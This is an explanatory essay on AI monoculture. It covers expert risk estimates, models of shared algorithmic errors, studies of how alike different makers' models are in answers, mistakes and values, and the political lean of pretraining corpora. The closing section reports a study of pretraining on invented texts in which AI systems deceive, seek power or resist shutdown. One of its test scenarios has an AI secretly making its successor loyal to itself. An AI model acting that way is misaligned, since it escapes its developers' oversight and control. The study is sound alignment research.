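These risks have no historical base rate, so estimates rely on expert judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

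Power centralisation ranked fourth by average severity under business as usual, scoring 3.47 out of 5, but the order of the top five risks means little because they all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. Their estimate fell to 11% with precautions, making it one of only five risks that stayed above 10%. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, by 26.8%.

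The 18% covers more than the risk of dictatorship. The category combines the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and it counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, alongside global democratic collapse. The panel may also overestimate the risk, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The study does show that people who work on AI risk put power centralisation in the same class as weapons and cyberattacks. They also gave a severity of 3.49 to competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems to get ahead. On this evidence, experts are about as worried about a race between many developers as they are about a few firms dominating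 the industry.

### Common failure

The third argument applies even if no one intends harm. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all use the same model and so make the same errors, the chance is 10%. Among 10,000 creditworthy applicants, all three lenders would reject 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

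Both cases produce 3,000 wrongful rejections. With independent lenders, these are spread across about 2,700 people, nearly all of whom get a loan elsewhere, while with a shared model they all fall on the same 1,000 people. Monoculture can therefore do damage without making any lender less accurate. Real lenders would fall between these two cases, because even separate models often learn from similar data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that systems built on shared pretrained components tend to exclude the same individuals. This matters for language models because many products are built on a few pretrained models.

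Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is mostly mistaken, at least for hiring. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whatever algorithms the employers use. An individual's chances needn't change either. Suppose two firms each hire one person, one after the other, from three candidates, and nothing is known about how the algorithms rank people. A shared algorithm can rank the three in six ways, and a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, of which 12 leave that candidate without a job. The chance of exclusion is a third in both cases. Separate algorithms do leave fewer people out under a fixed threshold like that of the three lenders, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes more places are available.

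The objection depends on whether the number of places is fixed. An employer with one vacancy fills it whether or not it shares an error with other employers. But a lender with enough capital can lend to everybody who passes its test, so an error shared among lenders does leave more people without credit. Most uses of language models resemble lending more than hiring, because the number of correct diagnoses or sound legal answers isn't fixed. A patient who asks three chatbots gains nothing from the second and third if they make the same error as the first.

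When many organizations rely on the same model, a flaw in it also affects all of them at once. If they used different models, the flaws would appear at different times, and the organizations still working could help the others. Critics often compare reliance on one model to planting a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

#### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Even without such shocks, a more accurate model may not improve the average decision, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or an algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The human rankings are independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate,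 but it gives both firms the same ranking.

Write *V*(H, A) for the average quality of the person a firm hires when it uses humans and its rival uses the algorithm, and likewise for the other combinations. If the rival uses humans, switching to the algorithm always pays, because it is more accurate and still independent of the rival's list. If the rival already uses the algorithm, the choice is harder. A firm that hires second from the same list gets the list's second choice, while a firm with its own list often gets that list's first choice. At equal accuracy the firm would do better with its own evaluators, so the algorithm has to be somewhat more accurate before it is worth adopting. At the break-even point,

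*V*(A, A) = *V*(H, A).

A more accurate rival also leaves worse candidates behind, so

*V*(H, A) < *V*(H, H).

Together these give *V*(A, A) < *V*(H, H). If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at the break-even point, each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, but both then hire weaker candidates on average than if they had both kept their human evaluators.

The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a less accurate rival must leave better candidates behind than a more accurate one would. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, but in the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The loss also disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, because choosing from a nearly perfect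 shared ranking yields nearly the best candidates.

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate small losses: about 4% in an example with two firms, and an average quality of 0.551 instead of 0.552 in one with three. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, firms that choose their advice selfishly achieve at least half the best possible total. This bound requires that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If there is no limit on how badly sources can violate this condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large. A model that systematically underrates some kind of applicant violates it, and this is the case that critics of monoculture worry about most.

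*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds mixed effects for applicants. More correlated rankings make the overall outcome more efficient, but they may widen inequality between groups if the correlation is stronger for one group than for another.

Markets may also correct some of the uniformity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market with language models as shippers and found extreme agreement on the first day. Whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the models did. But models may be worse than people at adjusting to such signals. The paper cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for differing, while human players diversified.

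Hedden and Raghavan accept in principle one objection to monoculture, that many different algorithms contain more information than one equally good algorithm. They add that a single system could combine all the algorithms and do at least as well as the diverse market, although they aren't sure this is practical. This point supports pluralistic development more than it undermines it, because somebody has to build the different models before anyone can combine them.

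### Value-setting

When OpenAI decides how ChatGPT should answer a question about abortion, or what tone a letter to a landlord should take, that decision becomes the default for around a billion users. If such a default changed the mind of one user in a hundred, it would affect about ten million people. OpenAI's main competitors also set defaults, though for fewer users.

That is influence, and influence is not always harm. Teachers, newspapers and encyclopaedias also change minds, and most people are glad that they do. For the choices of a few companies to be harmful, four things have to be true:

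1. The defaults change what users believe, write or decide, and the change outlasts the conversation.
2. The changes run mostly in the same direction, including across the other assistants that users could switch to.
3. Users have not knowingly accepted the influence and can't easily avoid it.
4. Someone is worse off as a result, by the users' own standards or because of effects on other people.

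An assistant that talked people out of smoking might meet the first three conditions, and few would call it harmful. The last condition is where people with different values disagree most, but not all harms of this kind depend on whose values are right. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes one in a mathematical model of authors who write with AI. Each author chooses how far to conform to the AI's style, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let *b* be the author's gain from conforming, *c* its cost and *θ* the value that the author places on sounding distinctive. If *b* is greater than *θ*, the best choice for the author is

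(*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*).

But other authors benefit from the contrast with this one. If that benefit is worth *t* in total, the best choice for the group replaces *θ* with *θ* + *t*. With *b* = 3 and *θ*, *t* and *c* all equal to 1, the author conforms to a degree of 2/3, while 1/2 would be best for the group. Everyone's writing is then more alike than the group would want, even though nobody has made a mistake or been deceived. The result requires *t* to be positive, so it would not apply to tax forms, where nobody values contrast, but it may well apply to fiction or political argument. The model shows how such a harm could arise but doesn't measure it.

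Lasting influence could also do harm by preventing correction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this as value lock-in, in which AI systems freeze present moral and political views before people have had time to improve on them. A model trained in 1850 on the respectable opinion of its day would have given users arguments for many views that almost everyone now rejects. Today's developers replace their models every few months, which makes literal freezing unlikely for now but also lets a company change the default for a billion people at short notice, without asking them.

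Defenders of the companies can answer that an assistant must have some default, and that none is neutral. Even refusing to discuss abortion implies a view on whether it should be discussed. Companies that sell to everyone have a commercial reason not to offend, and users can ask for another perspective or go to a competitor. A public body that built its own model would also have to choose defaults, and might choose worse ones.

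All of this is true, but it weakens the complaint about what the defaults contain more than the complaint about who chooses them. Citizens can vote out a government whose broadcaster they dislike, and readers usually know which way their newspaper leans, but ChatGPT's users have no vote and few of them could say which way it leans. This is a harm even when a company chooses well if one objects to unaccountable power itself and not only to its misuse. On either view, it matters that users can switch to another company's assistant, though switching helps little if that assistant gives much the same answers.

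## How different are the models that different makers produce?

Pluralistic development relies on the assumption that models from new makers would add views that existing models lack. Researchers have compared models' responses to open-ended requests, their mistakes on questions with a right answer, and the values they express in surveys. The evidence that models are alike is fairly good for mistakes and weaker for values, partly because values are hard to measure.

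### Open-ended requests

The 100 requests in the Artificial Hivemind study came from real conversations with a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, at settings that make the choice of words fairly random. They scored similarity by using a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

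Models often repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. To see whether the models could be told apart, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked the 50 that were most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, but would all have come from one if each model had its own distinct way of answering.

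Schaeffer and colleagues put the other end of this scale at about 22, the number of models the 50 answers would come from if the models were completely indistinguishable. Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, so by this measure the models are still somewhat distinct.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' averages for pairs of different models start at 0.71, so the lowest are about what one would expect from models with different ideas, and only the higher ones suggest convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that part of the effect remains, since 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But the original pairs were answers from the same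 model, so they are better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different makers' models give similar answers.

Whether any of this is unusual depends on how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the crowd workers had used a language model. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and found that models resemble one another much more than people do on creative tasks, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

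Some of the sameness disappears if the user asks for something unusual. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. So the models can produce some of the variety they leave out by default, but few people who want a slogan or a birthday poem will think to ask for it.

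### Shared mistakes

Testing models on questions with a right answer avoids the difficulty of scoring what their responses mean. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so cases where both are wrong are more informative. If a question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, most questions had ten options. When two of the 349 models there were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer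 to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

On HELM, having the same maker raised two models' predicted rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points, whereas two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. The maker mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared maker added nearly 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. On both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure.

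Comparison with random choice overstates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A good examiner includes a wrong option that appeals to students who half understand the subject, and two students can both choose it without copying. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose two unrelated models are each right 80% of the time. If every question were equally hard, they would both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so on yes-or-no questions they would agree 68% of the time. If instead both models always got the easier half of the questions right and each got 60% of the rest right, they would still be right 80% of the time but would agree 76% of the time, eight points more, because the questions vary in difficulty.

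Several studies in 2026 measured how strongly models' errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The studies used different tasks and definitions of error, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Models | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, 568 questions | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Estimating unfamiliar quantities | 15 small models | 0.59 |
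| Judging which of two answers is better | Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| Judging which of two answers is better | Frontier models with open-weight models | 0.07 |
| A set of 62 mixed tasks | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.4 or 0.6 may not sound like much, but it removes most of the benefit of asking several models. If *N* equally good models have errors that all correlate at *ρ*, the average of their answers is as reliable as the average of

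*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. The study of quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), calculates that 30 answers from different models are worth 1.65 independent ones. It found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. The study of judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), had six frontier models compare pairs of answers, and by the same formula they were worth 1.9 independent judges. Judges from different providers shared their errors about as much as two of Google's Gemini models did.

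The figure of 0.07 is the most encouraging for pluralistic development, because it shows that a different kind of model can make different mistakes. But the open-weight judges were also less accurate, so anyone who adds one for diversity has to accept some loss of quality.

The forecasting result comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Events that surprise everyone make even unrelated forecasters miss in the same direction, and the human figures come from earlier work, not the same 568 questions.

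Averages over pairs can hide the worst case, in which every model is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions and found that all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard calculation based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 0.1%. The excess remained when the pool had only one model from each provider. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the 16, since a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong, but they would have to explain nearly all of them to close the gap.

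*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) is closer to the concerns about culture. It asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about half the time, as if guessing, to produce that much overlap. Some of the overlap must come from obscure scripts that are hard for any model, but whatever the cause, a community that uses one of these scripts couldn't correct a shared error by asking a second or third assistant.

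*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is the exception in the table. The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, were nearly unrelated, while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90. Kim and colleagues found the opposite trend. The Claude and Gemini result does not outweigh the larger studies, because it covers a single pair of models and, with 62 tasks, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.36. But it does show that two leading companies can produce models that fail on different tasks.

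Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, because accurate models should agree about applicants who don't suit the job. Still, even when every firm chooses its own model, many people can be rejected by all of them.

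### Why models from different makers might be alike

Jiang and colleagues did not test for causes, but they suggest that makers in different regions share data pipelines, or that text written by one model ends up in the training data of another. Both explanations are plausible, because every developer can use the public web, and Olmo 3 and Apertus trained partly on answers written by other developers' models.

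Developers may also reward the same things. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared their ratings with scores from reward models and from language models used as judges. The automated scores matched the average human rating less closely when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed with one another. A developer who trains on such scores will teach a model to favour one answer over another that people like just as much. If rival developers use similar scoring models, their own models will come to favour similar answers. *Great Models Think Alike* provides some support for this, as it found that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, strengthens the trend towards similar mistakes.

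Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. The answer matters a lot to a new maker, who could fairly easily avoid copying other models' answers but would find it much harder to do without the public web.

### Early surveys of models' opinions

Models that make the same mistakes can still have different values, just as two people can make the same arithmetic error and vote for different parties. Researchers usually study a model's values by giving it an opinion survey written for people and comparing its answers with people's answers.

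The early results all suggested a Western lean, as *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) recounts. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that models' opinions mostly matched those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Also in 2023, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues studied opinions around the world and found that gaps in representation persisted even when they told a model to answer for a specific country.

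In 2024, Tao, Viberg and colleagues' *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map plots countries by their people's average answers to ten survey questions, including how important God is in their lives, whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether most people can be trusted. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduces the ten answers to two coordinates that preserve as much of the variation between countries as possible. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values.

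The GPT models expressed values close to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training data. If so, a model trained on different data should express different values. But all five models came from one American company, so the study could not show what another maker's models would be like.

### American and Chinese models

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, tested two American and two Chinese models. To get statements that people really argue about, they used the debating website Kialo and kept 281 that bore on at least one of six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each model considered the arguments for and against a statement, then agreed or disagreed. Each answer scored between −2 and +2 on the relevant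 dimension. For example, agreeing that marijuana should be as accessible as alcohol scored +2 for indulgence.

Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. In their main chart, the American and Chinese models differ in the same direction as American and Chinese people on all six dimensions. The American models mostly agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models mostly disagreed. The American models also agreed that everyone should have the right to decide when and how to die, and the Chinese models disagreed.

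That chart includes only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, so it was bound to show a gap. The pattern is less clear across all statements, as the table shows for American models questioned in English and Chinese models questioned in Chinese.

| A higher score means more | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
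| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every dimension, the two American models differ from each other by more than the American average differs from the Chinese average, and the same is true of the two Chinese models on every dimension except individualism. DeepSeek is more egalitarian than GPT and the most indulgent of the four, and on most dimensions it is closer to Llama than to Qwen. The national averages differ in the expected direction on five of the six dimensions, which is some evidence for a national pattern, but two models per country are too few to distinguish such a pattern from ordinary variation between companies.

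The scoring has weaknesses too. The same four models decided which statements were relevant to which dimension and which way an answer counted. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements and confirmed about 95% of the relevance judgments, but all four people came from the United States and Europe. Google Translate produced the Chinese versions, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

Whether or not the national pattern is real, changing the language of the question made no significant difference for most models and dimensions. Someone who writes to these models in Chinese therefore gets answers that reflect roughly the same values as the answers an English speaker gets. Where language did make a difference, the change wasn't always towards the speaker's culture. For example, DeepSeek became less accepting of unequal power in Chinese, although Chinese people score high on that dimension.

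### Testing the cultural map

Both kinds of study assume that a model has a stable position to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this assumption by putting the ten questions of the cultural map to 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. For each model and question they measured two kinds of noise:

- **Seed noise** is the variation when the model answers exactly the same prompt ten times. A language model picks its words partly at random, and the seed is the number that starts the random process.
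- **Prompt noise** is the variation across 30 versions of the instruction that precedes the question. Ten wordings, such as "You are a typical person" and "You are a world citizen", each appear in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone.

They then calculated how much the models' average answers to that question differed from one another. All three quantities are standard deviations, and together they give the noise-to-signal ratio:

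NSR = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

One question asked what a country should aim for in the next ten years, with options that included keeping order and protecting free speech. GPT-4o had a seed noise of 0.42 and a prompt noise of 1.14, and the spread between models was 0.67, so the ratio of its combined noise to the spread was about 2.3. GPT-4o's answer varied more with the wording of the instruction than the average answers of different models varied from one another. A single answer to this question is therefore almost no evidence of how GPT-4o compares with other models. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so its ratio was zero.

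Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the other 117, or 42%, and exceeded 2 in 14. Abortion was the least reliable question. Changing only the tone of the instruction moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but barely moved Qwen2.5-3B. A model can have a low ratio and still be sensitive to wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on homosexuality because other models gave such different answers, but 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer.

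#### How much the ratio proves

Nine of the 12 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the models behind popular assistants. These nine account for 40 of the 49 high ratios. The three commercial models had ratios above 1 on 9 of 30 questions, and six of those were GPT-4o's. Claude had only one high ratio, but this may make it look better than it is, because the study recorded no seed noise for Claude.

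The formula is also strict because it adds the sources of noise together. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that they chose addition as a cautious upper bound. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so statisticians usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. On the published figures, this method puts about 37 of the 117 ratios above 1 instead of 49. The ratio also describes the reliability of only one answer. A researcher who averages over many wordings and repetitions gets a steadier estimate.

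A more serious problem is that the denominator, the spread between models, can be small because the models agree. If every model in the world held the same opinions and each wavered slightly when questioned, the spread would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous. A high ratio can therefore mean either that the survey is too crude to detect differences or that there are hardly any to detect. These possibilities have opposite implications for pluralism, and the ratio can't distinguish them. It can still show that someone who claims a difference between two models hasn't established it yet.

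The broad Western lean holds regardless of small differences between models. All ten models with enough answers to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, including the Chinese ones. Mistral-7B, the model most sensitive to tone, started far enough into that half that a shift of 2.4 units the other way would have left it there. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further into that half.

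The models' exact positions follow no obvious pattern by maker or country. GPT-4o is about half a unit from Yi-6B, a Chinese model, but three units from GPT-4o-mini. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models are almost five units apart. Yi-6B had the noisiest answers, so its closeness to GPT-4o may be an accident. But if one company's models can be further apart than an American model and a Chinese one, a model's maker is a poor predictor of its position.

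#### A model built for Arabic speakers

AceGPT-7B seems to be a direct test of whether training for another culture changes a model's values. Its developers post-trained it on Arabic text and promoted it as a model for Arabic speakers. If the Western lean comes from the training data, AceGPT's values should be closer to those of the Arab countries than the other models' values are.

AceGPT had no position because a model needs an answer to every question to get one, and AceGPT refused to say how proud it was of its nationality in all 30 versions of the prompt. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, purely as an illustration, the nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They take this as evidence against a simple explanation based on training data.

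AceGPT's answers were too unreliable to support much of a conclusion either way. It gave a usable answer about God in only 4 of the 30 versions, and its answers on abortion jumped between the two ends of the scale. The questions were also in English, so the test missed whatever the model had learned to express only in Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad cite Naous and colleagues, who used a different method and found in 2024 that models favour Western cultural framing even when people address them in Arabic, as do models trained only on Arabic. That finding is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that training a model in a language doesn't automatically give it the values of the people who speak it.

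### What another maker would add

A new company that trains on the same web pages as existing ones, copies answers from their models and uses similar raters would probably add little diversity. The evidence for this is strongest on factual mistakes. Strong models share more of these than one would expect from independent makers. Large studies using different tasks have found this effect, though its size depends on the baseline. Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, but the similarity is smaller than Jiang and colleagues first reported.

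Evidence from several methods suggests that models' values generally lean Western, but no method yet justifies ranking individual models by culture or predicting a model's outlook from its maker's nationality. The third claim in the case for pluralism, that today's models express a narrow range of values, is therefore only partly established. Models lean the same way on average, but the differences among them are mostly measured too poorly to show how narrow the range is. Having more makers can still reduce dependence on any one company, but it would widen the range of views only if at least some of them trained their models differently, in ways that change what the models value.

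## How do the texts used in pretraining affect a model's values?

Pretraining is the obvious place to look for the source of a model's values because it uses most of the computation and nearly all of the text in training. Repeating it is expensive, so researchers often compare a finished model's opinions with those in its training texts. This can show that the two match, but to show that the texts cause the opinions, researchers have to change the texts, train again and see whether the opinions change.

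### Political opinions in three training corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with the texts they were trained on. They chose these models because the training data are public, mostly in English, and come from different collections. If all three collections lean the same way politically, it can't be because the makers reused one dataset, although two web crawls may still contain some of the same pages. For Olmo, the researchers also had the post-training data.

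They drew random samples of roughly 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each pretraining corpus, leaving out code, mathematics and other languages. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral group includes centrist texts and the many pages unrelated to politics.

| Texts | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
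|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Answer pairs | Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

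On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents had a political slant. The post-training data therefore contained less political text, but that text was weighted more heavily toward one side.

The ratios are approximate. On American news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A second check, by news outlet, also found more left-leaning text, but it is weaker evidence because its list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. The classifier's instructions also defined left and right by American party politics, with "estate tax" as a left-wing term and "death tax" as a right-wing one, so some texts, such as a defence of arranged marriage, have no obvious place on the scale.

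To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues needed a score that applied to both. For each of eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration, another language model judged whether a document supported the policy, opposed it or did neither. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the stance of the data is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

If 300 documents favour a policy and 100 oppose it, their stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the study used 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that tell voters which party they agree with, in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with 30 repetitions for each combination of six formulations and 12 instructions. Averaging the answers removes much of the noise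 that makes a model's single survey answers so unreliable. A model that always supported a policy would score 1, and one that always opposed it would score −1.

The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88 across seven model-data pairings. It was highest, at 0.96, for Olmo after supervised fine-tuning, but was already 0.91 to 0.92 before any post-training. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because Pythia often failed to give a usable answer.

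### What eight issues can and can't show

A correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence that models absorb the opinions in their data than it looks, because each correlation comes from only eight points. For Falcon2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve stages of Olmo, so the average mostly reflects one family of models.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left usually favours four of the policies (welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy) and opposes most of the other four. If the data and the model both lean left on all eight, and every stance has a strength of either 0.4 or 0.8, the correlation is 0.9 even when the strengths in the model are unrelated to those in the data. A correlation of 0.88 could therefore show only that both lean left, and not that the model has learned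 how strongly its texts favour or oppose each policy.

The larger difficulty is that the study's four pretraining corpora all lean the same way. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's opinions would probably match Olmo's data nearly as well as its own. The models differed in direction only on migration, where Pythia alone leaned slightly towards restriction. Its corpus doesn't explain this, since it leans the same way as the others on every issue. This is only weak evidence against an effect of the data, because so many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

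Other developers' models wrote most of the answers in the fine-tuning data, so the match with those data may also exist because Olmo inherited opinions that were already common among chatbots.

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causes. Their more important finding for pluralism is that English corpora collected and filtered in different ways by different teams had the same political direction, though sometimes a different strength. On liberal economic policy, the stance in The Pile and RefinedWeb was about twice as strong as in Olmo's corpora. A new developer that crawls the English web should expect much the same mixture. The study did not cover Hindi or Swahili text, or values that don't fit on a left-right scale, such as what people owe their parents.

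### Changing the texts and training again

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did change the texts. They wanted to know whether a model behaves worse because it has read so much about dangerous AI. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each with about 550 billion tokens of text:

- The baseline model had ordinary web text.
- The filtered model had the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents.
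- The third model had ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down.
- The fourth had the same amount of invented text in which AI systems face such choices and behave well.

Language models wrote the invented documents as news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and stories. For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 used articles and AI safety textbooks to write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions is misaligned, meaning that the AI would pursue its own ends against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can either follow the official specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

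| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The baseline model was therefore close to chance, and the model trained on texts about misbehaving AI was no different from chance. The large effect is the drop to 9%. Some of that drop could be recall, because the invented documents covered the article scenarios, with about 2,800 for each. But the rate fell just as far on the textbook scenarios, which had no documents written for them.

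Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI 9%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, but it was still large. But after post-training, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it, but they didn't test this.

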